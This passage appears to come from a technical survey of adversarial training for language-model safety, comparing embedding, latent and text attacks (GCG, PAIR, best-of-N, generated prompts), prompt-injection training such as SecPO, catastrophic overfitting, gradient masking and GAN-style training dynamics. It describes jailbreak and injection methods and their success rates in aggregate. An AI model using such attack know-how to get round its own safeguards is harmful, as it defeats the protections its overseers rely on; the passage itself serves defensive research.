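But their results already contained exceptions. On Mistral 7B, continuous training cut GCG's success rate from 87.5% to 17.5% of 40 requests, but PAIR's only from 90% to 77.5%. On Phi-3-mini, PAIR's rate stayed at 40%. The version that used the original model as an anchor, instead of harmless data, cut PAIR's rate to 7.5% on Mistral and 0% on Phi. Both versions shifted embeddings, so the choice of space can't by itself explain why the first version did little against PAIR. The anchored Mistral refused many more harmless requests, which may explain some of its advantage, but the anchored Phi refused fewer.

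Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer a theoretical reason to expect some carry-over. They study a simplified transformer that reads N worked examples of a linear regression problem and predicts the answer to a new one. During training, the adversary shifts the embedding of each example by up to ε. At test time it works on the raw inputs instead, before the model has embedded them, and shifts the last M of them by up to ρ each. For the solution of a slightly simplified training problem, they prove that the worst-case test error R satisfies

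$$R \;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

where the σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. With the embedding matrix held fixed, a larger ε in training lowers the first term, so practice against shifted embeddings gives a better guarantee against shifted inputs.

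This falls short of a guarantee for language models. The raw inputs in the theory are continuous vectors, so the test adversary never has to choose words. The upper bound on the error can also fall without the error itself changing, and the O(1) term doesn't shrink as ε grows. The effect can also be very small. If σ_min is 1, and ignoring the constants that the notation hides, raising ε from 0 to 0.05 increases the denominator from 1 to about 1.000006. The theorem makes carry-over plausible, but it doesn't explain drops as large as those seen in practice.

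Fu and Wang saw large drops in attack success when they applied ordinary continuous training to six real models. On Mistral 7B, the average success rate per attempt fell from 74.6% to 7.4% for GCG and from 56.0% to 12.2% for PAIR. But the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, which tests answer quality, also fell from 91.0% to 15.8%. A model that damaged may give poor answers to harmful requests too, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop is due to robustness. The drop on Qwen2.5 7B is easier to attribute to robustness, because GCG's success fell from 71.2% to 20.6% while the win rate fell only from 91.1% to 77.1%.

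Fu and Wang's theory also suggested an extra penalty that keeps the singular values close together. The penalty raised Mistral's win rate to 29.1% and Vicuna's from 36.7% to 65.1%, but somewhat weakened robustness against most attacks. On Llama 3.1 8B, however, it lowered the win rate from 45.7% to 29.7%.

### Prompts that the training data never came near

An attack on embeddings searches near the prompts in the training set, so if those are all blunt requests in the present tense, it searches only near requests of that kind. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that this is the main weakness of current methods. They distinguish failing to find the worst shift around a given prompt from failing to include enough kinds of prompt. A better attack during training reduces only the first error, so the model remains vulnerable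 to simple changes such as translating a request or putting it in the past tense.

To test this, they used a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. Given the opening of a harmful answer, it writes prompts that the answer could plausibly follow. The table shows how Llama 3 8B did on 100 harmful requests after various kinds of training. Each attack column gives the share of requests for which the attack obtained a harmful answer. Best-of-N repeatedly scrambles the letters and capitalization of a request at random. *MixAT* (2025) combines attacks on text with attacks on embeddings.

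| What training attacked or added | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Diffusion prompts | Any attack | XSTest harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Embeddings | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Activations (latent training) | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Text and embeddings (*MixAT*) | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
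| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| Diffusion prompts and embeddings | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

A developer who tested the embedding-trained model with only GCG, PAIR and best-of-N would have concluded that it was fairly safe, but the diffusion prompts broke it on 88 of 100 requests. They broke the latent-trained model on 94, although that difference is too small to rank the two methods with only 100 requests. The last column shows that the latent-trained model refused far more often than the original model on XSTest, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues measured 99.8% compliance on harmless requests. Their requests imitated the style of harmful ones, while XSTest uses alarming words.

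Embedding attacks are still useful despite these results. When the model was trained on diffusion prompts alone, best-of-N succeeded on 88% of requests, and adding the embedding attack reduced this to zero. Hu and colleagues therefore keep the attack in their method. They argue that the diffusion prompts provide variety and the embedding attack covers the neighbourhood of each prompt.

Variety helps only if the prompts are effective. Raising the number of diffusion prompts per harmful request from 1 to 16 reduced the diffusion attack's success rate from 54% to 22%. Using the 16 least effective of 1,000 generated prompts left it at 61%, so one effective prompt protected better than 16 weak ones.

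The 32% in the bottom row needs some caution because Hu and colleagues trained that model on prompts from the same kind of generator that they used to test it. The test requests were different, but the other models had not trained on this kind of attack at all. GCG, PAIR and best-of-N are fairer tests, and on those the method performs roughly as well as embedding training alone. Hu and colleagues also prove that training on generated prompts approximates training on real ones, with an error that depends on how closely the generator matches real language. Nobody knows how close that match is, so the theorem helps explain the method but doesn't guarantee that the model is robust.

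Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* that continuous adversarial training averages the loss over all its examples, so a few very hard ones can have little influence. Their method, WARDEN, weights each example in proportion to exp(loss/τ), so a smaller τ puts more weight on the hardest examples. In a batch with nine losses of 1 and one loss of 5, ordinary averaging gives the hard example 10% of the weight, while WARDEN with τ = 2 gives it about 45%.

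For the anchored version of continuous training, this cut the average success rate of four kinds of attack on Mistral 7B from 44.1% to 20.6%, without changing the embedding attack. One variant on Llama 3 8B reached a 0% attack success rate, but it answered only 65% of simple harmless requests.

### Continuous attacks against prompt injection

Embedding attacks look less promising for training against prompt injection. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried a continuous attack as a low-compute way to train a model to ignore instructions hidden in documents. They inserted ten adjustable embeddings into each injected instruction, starting from common words such as "the" and "of". They tuned these for five or ten steps to make the model obey the injection, then trained the model to ignore it. They compared this method with "static" training, which uses injections written from fixed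 templates.

The undefended model, Llama 3.1 8B, obeyed at least one of six test injections in 98.1% of cases. Static training reduced this to 1.8%. The six versions trained with continuous attacks, which differed in the number of steps and the position of the adjustable embeddings, obeyed at least one injection in 2.2% to 7.0% of cases. More steps improved security but damaged the model. One of the two versions that reached 2.2% scored 25.9% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, compared with 46.7% after static training.

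This test was narrow because its six injections came from fixed templates, which favours a model trained on templates. When Chen and colleagues attacked the static model with searches that adapt to it, the attack success rate rose from 1.8% to between 84.6% and 95.1%. They report no such tests for the continuous versions. The experiment therefore shows that training on continuous attacks gave no extra protection against simple injections, but it doesn't show which model would better resist a determined attacker.

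Chen and colleagues went back to attacking text. Their training loop uses PAIR, in which one language model proposes injections and another scores the results. It tries 240 injections for each training example and runs the searches for a whole batch in parallel. Training Llama 3.1 8B this way took 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs, which would have been hard to achieve with so little compute in 2024. Attacking text is now a practical alternative to the fast attacks on vectors.

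They also changed the loss. The static method uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer a good response to a bad one by a wider margin than a reference model does. The reference is the undefended model reading the same injected document, and it strongly prefers the bad response. SecPO shows the reference model the clean document instead. Let M(x) be the log-odds by which the model in training favours the good response when it reads x, and M₀(x) the same quantity for the undefended model. The SecPO loss is then

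$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,M(\text{injected})-M_0(\text{clean})\,]\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The DPO loss is the same except that it uses M₀(injected) in place of M₀(clean). An invented example shows why this reference matters. The model in training is equally likely to ignore the injection or obey it, while the undefended model's log-odds favour the bad response by 50 on the injected document and the good one by 50 on the clean document. With β = 0.1, the SecPO loss is −log σ(−5), or about 5. The DPO loss is −log σ(5), or about 0.007, so training has almost nothing left to correct and the log would show a nearly perfect score, even though the model is as likely to obey the attacker as to ignore it.

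The next table shows the effect of each of the two changes separately on Llama 3.1 8B. The first two attacks had up to 800 tries per test case, and the third, a trained attacker, had 10. None of the three attacks appeared in training.

| Adaptive attack | Static training, DPO | PAIR in training, DPO | PAIR in training, SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| TAP (tree search) | 84.6% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
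| PISmith (trained attacker) | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |

Switching to a strong text attack made the larger difference in percentage points, but the new loss more than halved what remained. All six continuous versions used ordinary DPO, so the loss may explain some of their poor results. Chen and colleagues don't report a continuous attack combined with the SecPO loss, which would help settle this.

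### Latent training can concentrate refusal

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, found that on Llama 2 7B latent training was not most useful against attackers who have the model's weights, even though such attackers can alter activations directly. Latent training had concentrated refusal in fewer directions of the model's activation space. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation between harmful and harmless requests, compared with about 54% in the baseline and 49% after embedding-space training.

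With each model's own main refusal direction removed, the latent-trained model refused 16.9% of harmful requests, the baseline 20.4% and the embedding-trained model 38.1%. The confidence intervals of the first two overlap, so the firmer result is that the embedding-trained model refused more often than either. Abbas and colleagues tested only this one 7B model, and their latent training shifted activations at a single layer, while Sheshadri and colleagues attacked four layers. The result may not apply to the newer method, but it is a good reason to test activations separately even when a model has trained against attacks on them.

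### Comparing the training space with the test space

A developer can find out whether protection has carried over by building a table like the one for Llama 3 8B, with a row for each space attacked in training and a column for each space an attacker might use. All the rows should start from the same model and use the same data, outer loss and number of updates, so that only the inner attack changes. Published comparisons are rarely this controlled, so the cause of a difference is often unclear.

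One row of the comparison should be a model trained without an inner attack. Training with a continuous attack cut successful injections from 98.1% in the undefended model to 2.2%, but static training, which has no inner attack, cut them to 1.8%. The continuous attack therefore added nothing on that test. The static row also shows how much of the improvement in Llama 3 came from ordinary refusal training.

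The columns should include a new attack in the space used for training, which the table for Llama 3 8B lacks. If a model trained on embedding attacks resists new ones but fails against text attacks, the protection has not transferred to text, and running more steps of the same attack is unlikely to help. If the model fails against both, the training attack was probably too weak or the training too short, and those problems are worth fixing before changing the space.

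Text attacks need more than one column because results can differ as widely as 4% for GCG and 88% for diffusion prompts. A suffix search, a rewriting attack such as PAIR, and prompts sampled from a broad generator test different things. It helps to mark every cell where the test attack resembles the training attack, since a low number there is weaker evidence of robustness. The last column should give the share of harmless requests answered.

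## Checking that the attack used in training has not stopped working

A falling training loss may mean only that the inner attack has stopped finding the model's failures. Most of what researchers know about this problem comes from image classifiers, which they can train in minutes and attack thousands of times.

### Two ways to lower the same loss

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, described the problem as a degenerate minimum of the training objective. They studied single-step attacks, which compute the gradient once and then move every pixel as far as the limit allows. The best known is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

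$$\delta_{\text{FGSM}} = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(\theta;\,x,y)\big)$$

Here ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel. If the loss is a linear function of the pixels within that limit, FGSM finds the exact worst case, because each pixel affects the loss independently and the attack moves each one by ε in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss is curved, FGSM can end at a much lower loss than the worst case. For example, as one pixel gets brighter, the loss might rise from 0 to 1 at ε/2 and fall back to 0 at ε. FGSM follows the initial upward slope for the full ε and ends where the loss is 0. PGD with steps of ε/4 stops at the peak.

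A flexible enough network can therefore bring the training loss close to zero in two ways. It can become robust, so that no allowed change causes a high loss, or it can reach a state in which

$$\ell(\theta;\,x+\delta_{\text{FGSM}},\,y)\;\ll\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell(\theta;\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

The second state is possible because FGSM uses the model's own gradient, so every update to the model also changes the attack.

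Tramèr and colleagues found this state in a version of Inception v3 that an earlier team had adversarially trained on ImageNet photographs, using a single-step attack with a limit of 16/256. They couldn't compute the true maximum loss, so they used an iterative attack as a stand-in. The single-step attack reached 19% of the iterative attack's loss on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained version. The table shows how often the trained network mislabelled images under different attacks. With no attack, it mislabelled 22.0% of them.

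| Attack on the adversarially trained network | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Single step, as in training | 26.6% |
| Single step, computed on a different network (Inception v4) | 36.3% |
| Two gradient steps | 58.3% |
| Small random step, then a single gradient step | 64.8% |

The attack used in training barely raised the error rate, but taking one small random step before the attack more than doubled it. The random step also raised the error rate more than an extra gradient step did, so near the original image, the network's gradient was less useful to the attack than a random direction.

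Perturbations computed on the adversarially trained Inception v3 fooled other networks less often than those computed on the ordinary Inception v3. Against Inception v4, the error rates were 31.1% and 39.2% respectively. Training had therefore made the attack itself worse, because if the network had only learned to resist the attack, perturbations computed on it should have fooled other networks just as often. Its gradients were larger on average than the ordinary network's, so a developer who monitored only gradient size would have missed the problem.

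### Catastrophic overfitting in image classifiers

Single-step training is attractive because it is fast. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) needed about 25 seconds per epoch with one attack step and 105 seconds with seven. They trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with perturbations limited to 8/255. For the final test, they ran PGD for 50 steps from each of 10 random starting points.

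| Inner attack during training | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under the PGD test |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| The same, stopped early | 71.1% | 38.9% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% |

Wong and colleagues named the failure in the first and fourth rows catastrophic overfitting. In the third row, one-step training with a random start and a moderate step size came within five points of the accuracy of seven-step training, so one step can be enough. But raising the step size from 10/255 to 16/255 reduced robustness from 46% to zero, while accuracy on ordinary images improved slightly.

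Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded the collapse during a run with the same limit. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD dropped suddenly from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. For more than 20 epochs before that, FGSM had been an excellent substitute for the stronger attack, and the average loss under PGD had never been more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM. A developer who compared the two attacks in epoch 15 and then stopped checking would have missed the failure.

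Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, examined the same kind of run every 100 batches. In one interval, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on ordinary images rose from 73% to 80%. Pan also kept a running average of the network's weights, which stayed robust throughout. Moving in a straight line from this average to the collapsed weights destroyed 69% to 77% of the robustness, but the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along the whole path, so minimizing it did almost nothing to move the weights back.

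A weak check can also miss the collapse. In Pan's runs, robust accuracy measured with a PGD attack of three 2/255 steps rose to 86% while the ten-step attack was breaking the network. Three such steps can move a pixel by at most 6/255, which is less than the limit used in training.

### Why the one-step attack fails

Wong and colleagues suspected that the training examples lacked variety. When FGSM starts from the original image, it changes each pixel by either the full limit or nothing, so the network never trains on changes in between.

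Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this idea by forcing ten-step PGD to change every pixel by the maximum allowed amount as well. Training against this restricted attack gave 50.6% robust accuracy, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD, so variety was not the important factor.

They blamed a loss of local linearity instead. To measure it they defined gradient alignment, which compares the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point η nearby:

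$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x\ell(\theta;x,y),\;\nabla_x\ell(\theta;x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

An alignment of 1 means that the gradient points the same way throughout the allowed region, so one step is enough. A value near 0 means that the gradient at the image is almost useless for predicting the gradient a short distance away. During the collapse, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. The explanation also accounts for why a random start helps, since it makes the average perturbation smaller and the linear approximation is better for smaller perturbations. Shortening the step to 7/255 without randomness worked about as well (45.4% against 45.6%, both with early stopping).

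*Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a collapsed network that classified 75.9% of ordinary images correctly but 99.3% of images with an FGSM perturbation. If the perturbation had become mere noise, the two figures should have been similar. Instead, it seemed to reveal the correct label to the network.

FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation can carry information about that label. To test whether the network was using this information, He and colleagues gave each image a random label and computed the perturbation that should push the network away from that label. A normal network would predict the random label at most 10% of the time. After the collapse, the network predicted it more than 90% of the time with a perturbation limit of 16/255 and about 40% of the time with 8/255, because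 it relied on the label information in the perturbation and less on the image.

Much of the network's accuracy under FGSM depended on one channel in its first layer. Removing that channel cut this accuracy from 99.3% to 13.0% and left accuracy on ordinary images almost unchanged. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the perturbations to backdoor triggers, which are patterns that make a network produce a chosen label.

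The two explanations are compatible, because a network that reads the perturbation must respond sharply to small changes in pixels, which would also destroy local linearity. Neither experiment shows which change comes first. The 40% figure suggests that reading the perturbation is only part of the explanation at the smaller limit.

The collapse can also happen in multi-step training. He et al. saw it with a limit of 16/255, and adding more steps didn't prevent it when each step was 12/255 or larger. *SORA* (2026) lists random noise, gradient alignment and adaptive step sizes among the remedies researchers have tried, and new ones are still appearing.

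### Gradient masking

Gradient masking, where gradients no longer lead to real failures, can arise by accident, as in catastrophic overfitting, or from the design of a defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can cause it. The defence may include an operation with no usable derivative, add randomness that makes any single gradient unreliable, or chain so many computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes.

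They examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven depended on such effects. They broke six of these completely and the seventh partially, within the limits each defence's developers had set. One of their methods targets defences that clean up the image before classifying it. The attack runs the cleaning step normally but computes the gradient as if the step had left the image unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but accurate enough to guide the attack.

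Adversarial training with PGD was one of the two defences that did not mask gradients. The results of the stronger, gradient-free attack that Uesato and colleagues ran against it agree with this. Adversarial training can therefore avoid masking, which is a risk when the attack used in training is weak or when the defence has certain designs.

### Robust overfitting

Robustness can also decline while the inner attack is working properly. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network against PGD. Its error rate on attacked test images fell to 43.2% shortly after they first lowered the learning rate, at epoch 100, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, even though the loss on attacked training images kept falling. On ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 4/255, the error rate rose from a low of 62.7% to 85.5%.

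This is robust overfitting. The network learns to resist attacks on its training images, but past a certain point that makes it worse at resisting attacks on new ones. Catastrophic overfitting looks different because a strong attack succeeds even on the training images. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found further evidence that the two are separate. A penalty that kept gradients aligned prevented the sudden collapse seen in catastrophic overfitting, but longer training still slightly reduced robustness on test images.

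The remedy is to save copies of the model during training and keep the one that performs best under attack on held-out data. Rice and colleagues found that this matched the gains of nearly all the more elaborate methods published since PGD training. They picked the best copy using the test set, which slightly inflates the result, so a developer should choose the copy using one set of examples and report results on another.

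### Whether this happens in language models

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published report of catastrophic overfitting in language-model fine-tuning. There are two reasons to expect it to be rarer there. First, the common methods use multi-step attacks. Fu and Wang used ten steps on embeddings, and *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) used 16 steps for latent adversarial training. Second, the runs are short. Fu and Wang updated each model only 60 times, while the collapse that He and colleagues saw at 8/255 came after more than 8,000 updates.

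The lack of reports of collapse is only weak evidence against it, because the usual tests would not identify it. Most of them attack a finished model with text, and if the model fails, that may only mean that its protection against embedding attacks did not carry over to text. Detecting a collapse would take a stronger embedding attack than the one used in training.

The strength of the inner attack matters in language models. With the continuous attacks Chen and colleagues tried, ten steps gave better security than five. This suggests that five steps missed some failures, but it isn't evidence of a collapse. For attacks on text, the greater difficulty is probably still coverage because, as *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) points out, the space of possible inputs is vast and diverse.

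### The checks and what they cost

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masked gradients, and each suggests a check. The signs are that single-step attacks beat iterative ones, attacks without access to the model's gradients beat those with access, random sampling finds failures that gradient attacks miss, attacks with no limit on perturbation size still fail on some inputs, and raising the limit doesn't make attacks more successful.

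The table gives rough compute requirements for the CIFAR-10 setting, where one epoch of single-step training takes about 100,000 gradient computations, two for each of the 50,000 images.

| Check | Example | Approximate cost | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger attack on one batch | 5 PGD steps on 128 images | 640 gradients, or 0.6% of an epoch | Accuracy far below that under the training attack |
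| More steps and restarts | 50 steps from 10 starts on 128 images | 64,000 gradients, or 64% of an epoch | Accuracy keeps falling as the search grows |
| Gradient-free attack | 100,000 random points for each of 100 images | 10 million forward passes | Failures that PGD missed |
| Transferred attack | Stored perturbations from another model | One forward pass per image | More success than the direct attack |
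| Larger attack budget | 10 PGD steps at 5 limits on 128 images | 6,400 gradients, or 6% of an epoch | Success levels off or falls |

The first check takes little enough compute to run every epoch. Wong and colleagues obtained the 38.9% in their table by using it to stop training before the collapse. It works on training images because catastrophic overfitting affects those too. The attack must be strong enough to reach the limit, as the misleading three-step result shows.

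Checking once per epoch is enough to detect a collapse, but too infrequent to predict it. Pan found that the cosine similarity between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack dropped from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell. Running ten PGD steps on one batch in every 50 would reveal that drop and add about 10% to the compute used by single-step training.

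Adding steps and restarts to an attack should eventually stop lowering the model's accuracy. When Wong and colleagues tested an ImageNet classifier, going from one restart to ten lowered its accuracy only from 43.46% to 43.43%. A plateau like this is reassuring but not conclusive, because every restart follows the same kind of gradient. Ten restarts still missed the failure in the handwritten "eight".

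A gradient-free attack avoids that weakness but takes much more compute, so it makes sense to save it for a few examples and checkpoints. For a model trained on embedding attacks, the closest equivalent is to try random shifts to the embeddings within the same limit. Scrambling the letters of a prompt also needs no gradients, but it tests at the same time whether the model's robustness carries over to text.

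Transferred attacks take little compute because the developer can compute them once and reuse them, but they are usually weaker than direct attacks. An ordinary Inception v3 had an error rate of 69.6% under its own single-step attack and 43.8% under one transferred from Inception v4. If a transferred attack does beat the direct attack, that is therefore strong evidence of masking, though a failed transferred attack proves little. For language models, the model before fine-tuning is a convenient source of transferred attacks because its embeddings are the same size as the fine-tuned model's.

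The budget check exposes a collapsed network particularly clearly. He and colleagues gradually lengthened the FGSM step on one image. The network's confidence in the right label first fell, then rose again as the step approached the training limit, so enlarging the attack was now helping the network. For a language model, an embedding attack with no limit should be able to force almost any answer. If it can't, the attack needs to be fixed before its results are informative.

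Checks take up a larger share of the compute in short fine-tuning runs. Each of Fu and Wang's updates used a batch of 64 that included 8 adversarial examples, with ten attack steps each. That comes to about 8,600 gradient computations over 60 updates. Running a 50-step attack on eight examples after every tenth update would add 2,400, or a little over a quarter. The added compute is still small because the whole run is short.

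A model that passes all these checks may still not be robust. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a conclusive test, although some defences mask gradients without showing them. They focused on defences that add random noise. Pan reports a different exception, a run in which accuracy under ten-step PGD stayed high on the validation images while robustness on the test images disappeared.

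### When the inner attack stops finding failures

Developers can easily accept a falling attack success rate without question because it is what they hope to see, but the model may still be vulnerable. When Chen and colleagues trained with SecPO, their search rarely found effective injections after step 30, yet adaptive attacks on the finished model still succeeded in 7% to 12% of cases.

The developer should first check that the attack isn't broken by running the same code against the original, undefended model, which takes a few minutes. If the attack fails there too, the fault lies in the code, the settings or the judge. The developer should also send the current model some harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything will defeat any attack that seeks harmful answers.

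If both tests come out well, a stronger attack of the same type can narrow down the cause. It should run on training examples and on examples the model has never seen.

| Training attack | Stronger attack, training examples | Stronger attack, new examples | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely succeeds | Often succeeds | Often succeeds | The training attack has become too weak |
| Rarely succeeds | Rarely succeeds | Often succeeds | Robust overfitting |
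| Rarely succeeds | Rarely succeeds | Rarely succeeds | Robustness to this type of attack, or a search that is still too weak |

It helps to compare losses as well as success rates. Even if both attacks fail on each of 100 requests, the stronger attack may still be making harmful answers far more likely. The ratio of the two losses was close to 1 before the collapse that Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded, so a sudden rise in this ratio is worth investigating even if no attack has succeeded yet.

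When the training attack has become too weak, the developer should return to a copy of the model saved before this happened and strengthen the attack before continuing. Returning to the earlier copy without strengthening the attack may only delay another collapse. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism* found that fine-tuning a collapsed network on clean images helped briefly, but the problem tended to recur.

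The failure also has to be caught quickly. Pan tried resetting the network to a running average of its weights whenever validation accuracy under PGD fell too far below its best value. With a threshold of 8 points, one run recovered and finished with 50.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. With a threshold of 10 points, the reset came one epoch later, after the average had also begun to fail, and the same run finished at 7.9%.

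## Telling progress from cycling when two models train against each other

A developer can test a fixed search such as PGD by comparing it with a stronger version. A learned attacker is harder to assess because its success rate depends on two changing models. Suppose an attacker succeeds 20% of the time in round 5 and again in round 50. Both models may have improved a great deal, or neither may have changed. The defender may also have learned to resist new attacks while forgetting how to resist old ones, in which case the two models may be cycling.

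### Generative adversarial networks

Generative adversarial networks, or GANs, train two neural networks against each other, usually to produce realistic images. The generator G turns random numbers z into an artificial image G(z). The discriminator D looks at an image x, which may be real or artificial, and outputs D(x), its estimate of the probability that the image is real. Both networks train on one objective:

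$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{data}}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

The discriminator raises this quantity by giving real images a high probability and artificial images a low one. The generator lowers it by making images that the discriminator classifies as real, much as an attacker tries to write prompts that get past a defender.

Goodfellow (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, derives the best discriminator for a given generator. It outputs p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_G(x)), where p_data(x) and p_G(x) are the probability densities of x among real and generated images. If the generator reproduces the real distribution exactly, the discriminator outputs 1/2 for every image, and the objective equals 2 log(1/2), or about −1.39. This is a Nash equilibrium, but training isn't guaranteed to reach it.

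### How two learners can circle an equilibrium

Goodfellow illustrates the difficulty with a game in which each player controls one number. One player chooses x to make the product xy small, and the other chooses y to make it large. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. The gradient of xy is y with respect to x, and x with respect to y, so if both players take a gradient step of size h at the same time, the new values are

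$$x_{t+1}=x_t-h\,y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+h\,x_t$$

Squaring both equations and adding them gives

$$x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2=(1+h^2)\,(x_t^2+y_t^2)$$

Each step therefore multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 + h²). With h = 0.1, the distance grows by a factor of about 1.005 per step, or about 1.64 over 100 steps. The pair spirals outwards, completing a turn about every 63 steps, even though each player always moves in the direction that improves its own result. The product xy swings above and below its equilibrium value of zero, so a developer who watched only xy would repeatedly see it return to the right value.

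Lowering the learning rate slows the spiral but doesn't stop it. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, prove that when both players update at once, the distance from equilibrium grows at every learning rate. If the players take turns at a moderate learning rate, they settle into a stable cycle but still don't converge.

Mescheder and colleagues study a tiny GAN in which all the real data sit at a single point, the generator places all its output at one movable point, and the discriminator is a straight line. With the simplest loss, this is exactly the xy game. It helps explain the cycling because the discriminator's slope grows steeper as it pushes the generator towards the real data. The slope is steepest when the generator arrives, so it pushes the generator past the data.

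To fix this, they favour penalising the discriminator's slope. In the xy game, this means subtracting γy²/2 from the second player's payoff, so that its update becomes y + h(x − γy). With h = 0.1 and γ = 1, the distance from equilibrium falls to about 1% of its starting value in 100 steps. The penalty has to be large enough for the step size. With γ = 0.05 and the same h, the pair would still spiral outwards.

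For full-sized networks, Mescheder and colleagues penalise the squared gradient of the discriminator's output with respect to the image. They prove that, under some conditions on the networks, training with this penalty converges if it starts close enough to equilibrium. In their image experiments, which included a single model for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, training was stable with the penalty but soon led to mode collapse without it.

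Adding random noise to the images also restores convergence near equilibrium for the usual GAN loss. This works through the curvature of the loss, so noise doesn't help in the plain xy game, whose loss has no curvature. Giving the discriminator a fixed number of extra updates for each generator update doesn't restore convergence in the tiny GAN.

These remedies don't transfer directly to an attacker that writes text. The gradient penalty needs inputs that can change smoothly, and Goodfellow points out that the original GAN method can't generate discrete data such as words. The closest equivalent for a language model is probably the penalty for drifting from its original behaviour. That could damp the swings, but it pulls the model towards its starting point, which may not be near an equilibrium.

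### Losses against a moving opponent

An ordinary test loss compares a model with fixed data, so a lower loss means a better model. A generator's loss depends on the current discriminator, and it can rise while the images improve if the discriminator improves faster. *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs* (Grnarova, Levy and colleagues, 2018) calls the two loss curves largely uninformative for this reason, since each player can undo the other's progress. Even reaching the equilibrium value of −1.39 is weak evidence, because a discriminator that has learned nothing and outputs 1/2 for every image gives the same value, however poor the generator is.

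Grnarova and colleagues propose measuring the *duality gap* instead. Let M(u, v) be the objective when the minimising player uses u and the maximising player uses v. Then

$$\mathrm{DG}(u,v)=\max_{v'}M(u,v')-\min_{u'}M(u',v)$$

To compute the gap, we freeze each player in turn, find the opponent that does the most damage to it, and take the difference between the two results. The gap is never negative, and it is zero only at an equilibrium. In the xy game with x and y both limited to the range from −1 to 1, the gap is |x| + |y|. At x = 0.5 and y = 0, the product is 0, just as it is at equilibrium, but the gap is 0.5. After another 100 steps of size 0.1, the gap has grown to about 1.13, which shows that the players are spiraling away from equilibrium.

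Measuring the duality gap for real networks requires training the two worst-case opponents. Grnarova and colleagues use one set of data to train the GAN, a second to train the opponents and a third to measure the gap, since reusing data would bias the estimate. In one of their experiments, a generator of handwritten digits produced only a single digit. Its duality gap was flat, which could be mistaken for convergence, but it stayed above zero, so the level of the gap matters as well as its trend.

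Each new opponent starts as a copy of the current one and trains for a fixed number of steps, which saves computation. Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues (2020), in *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training*, show that this estimation process limits what the gap can reveal, and *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) attributes this to vanishing gradients. If the current opponent has no useful gradient to follow, its copy has none either, so the estimated gap stays small even when a much better opponent exists. Perturbing the networks before training the new opponents helps.

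In safety training, the first term of the gap matters most because it measures the worst that any attacker could do to the frozen defender. Training a new attacker against that defender gives a lower bound on this term. Training several attackers from different starting points makes it less likely that they all get stuck in the same local optimum.

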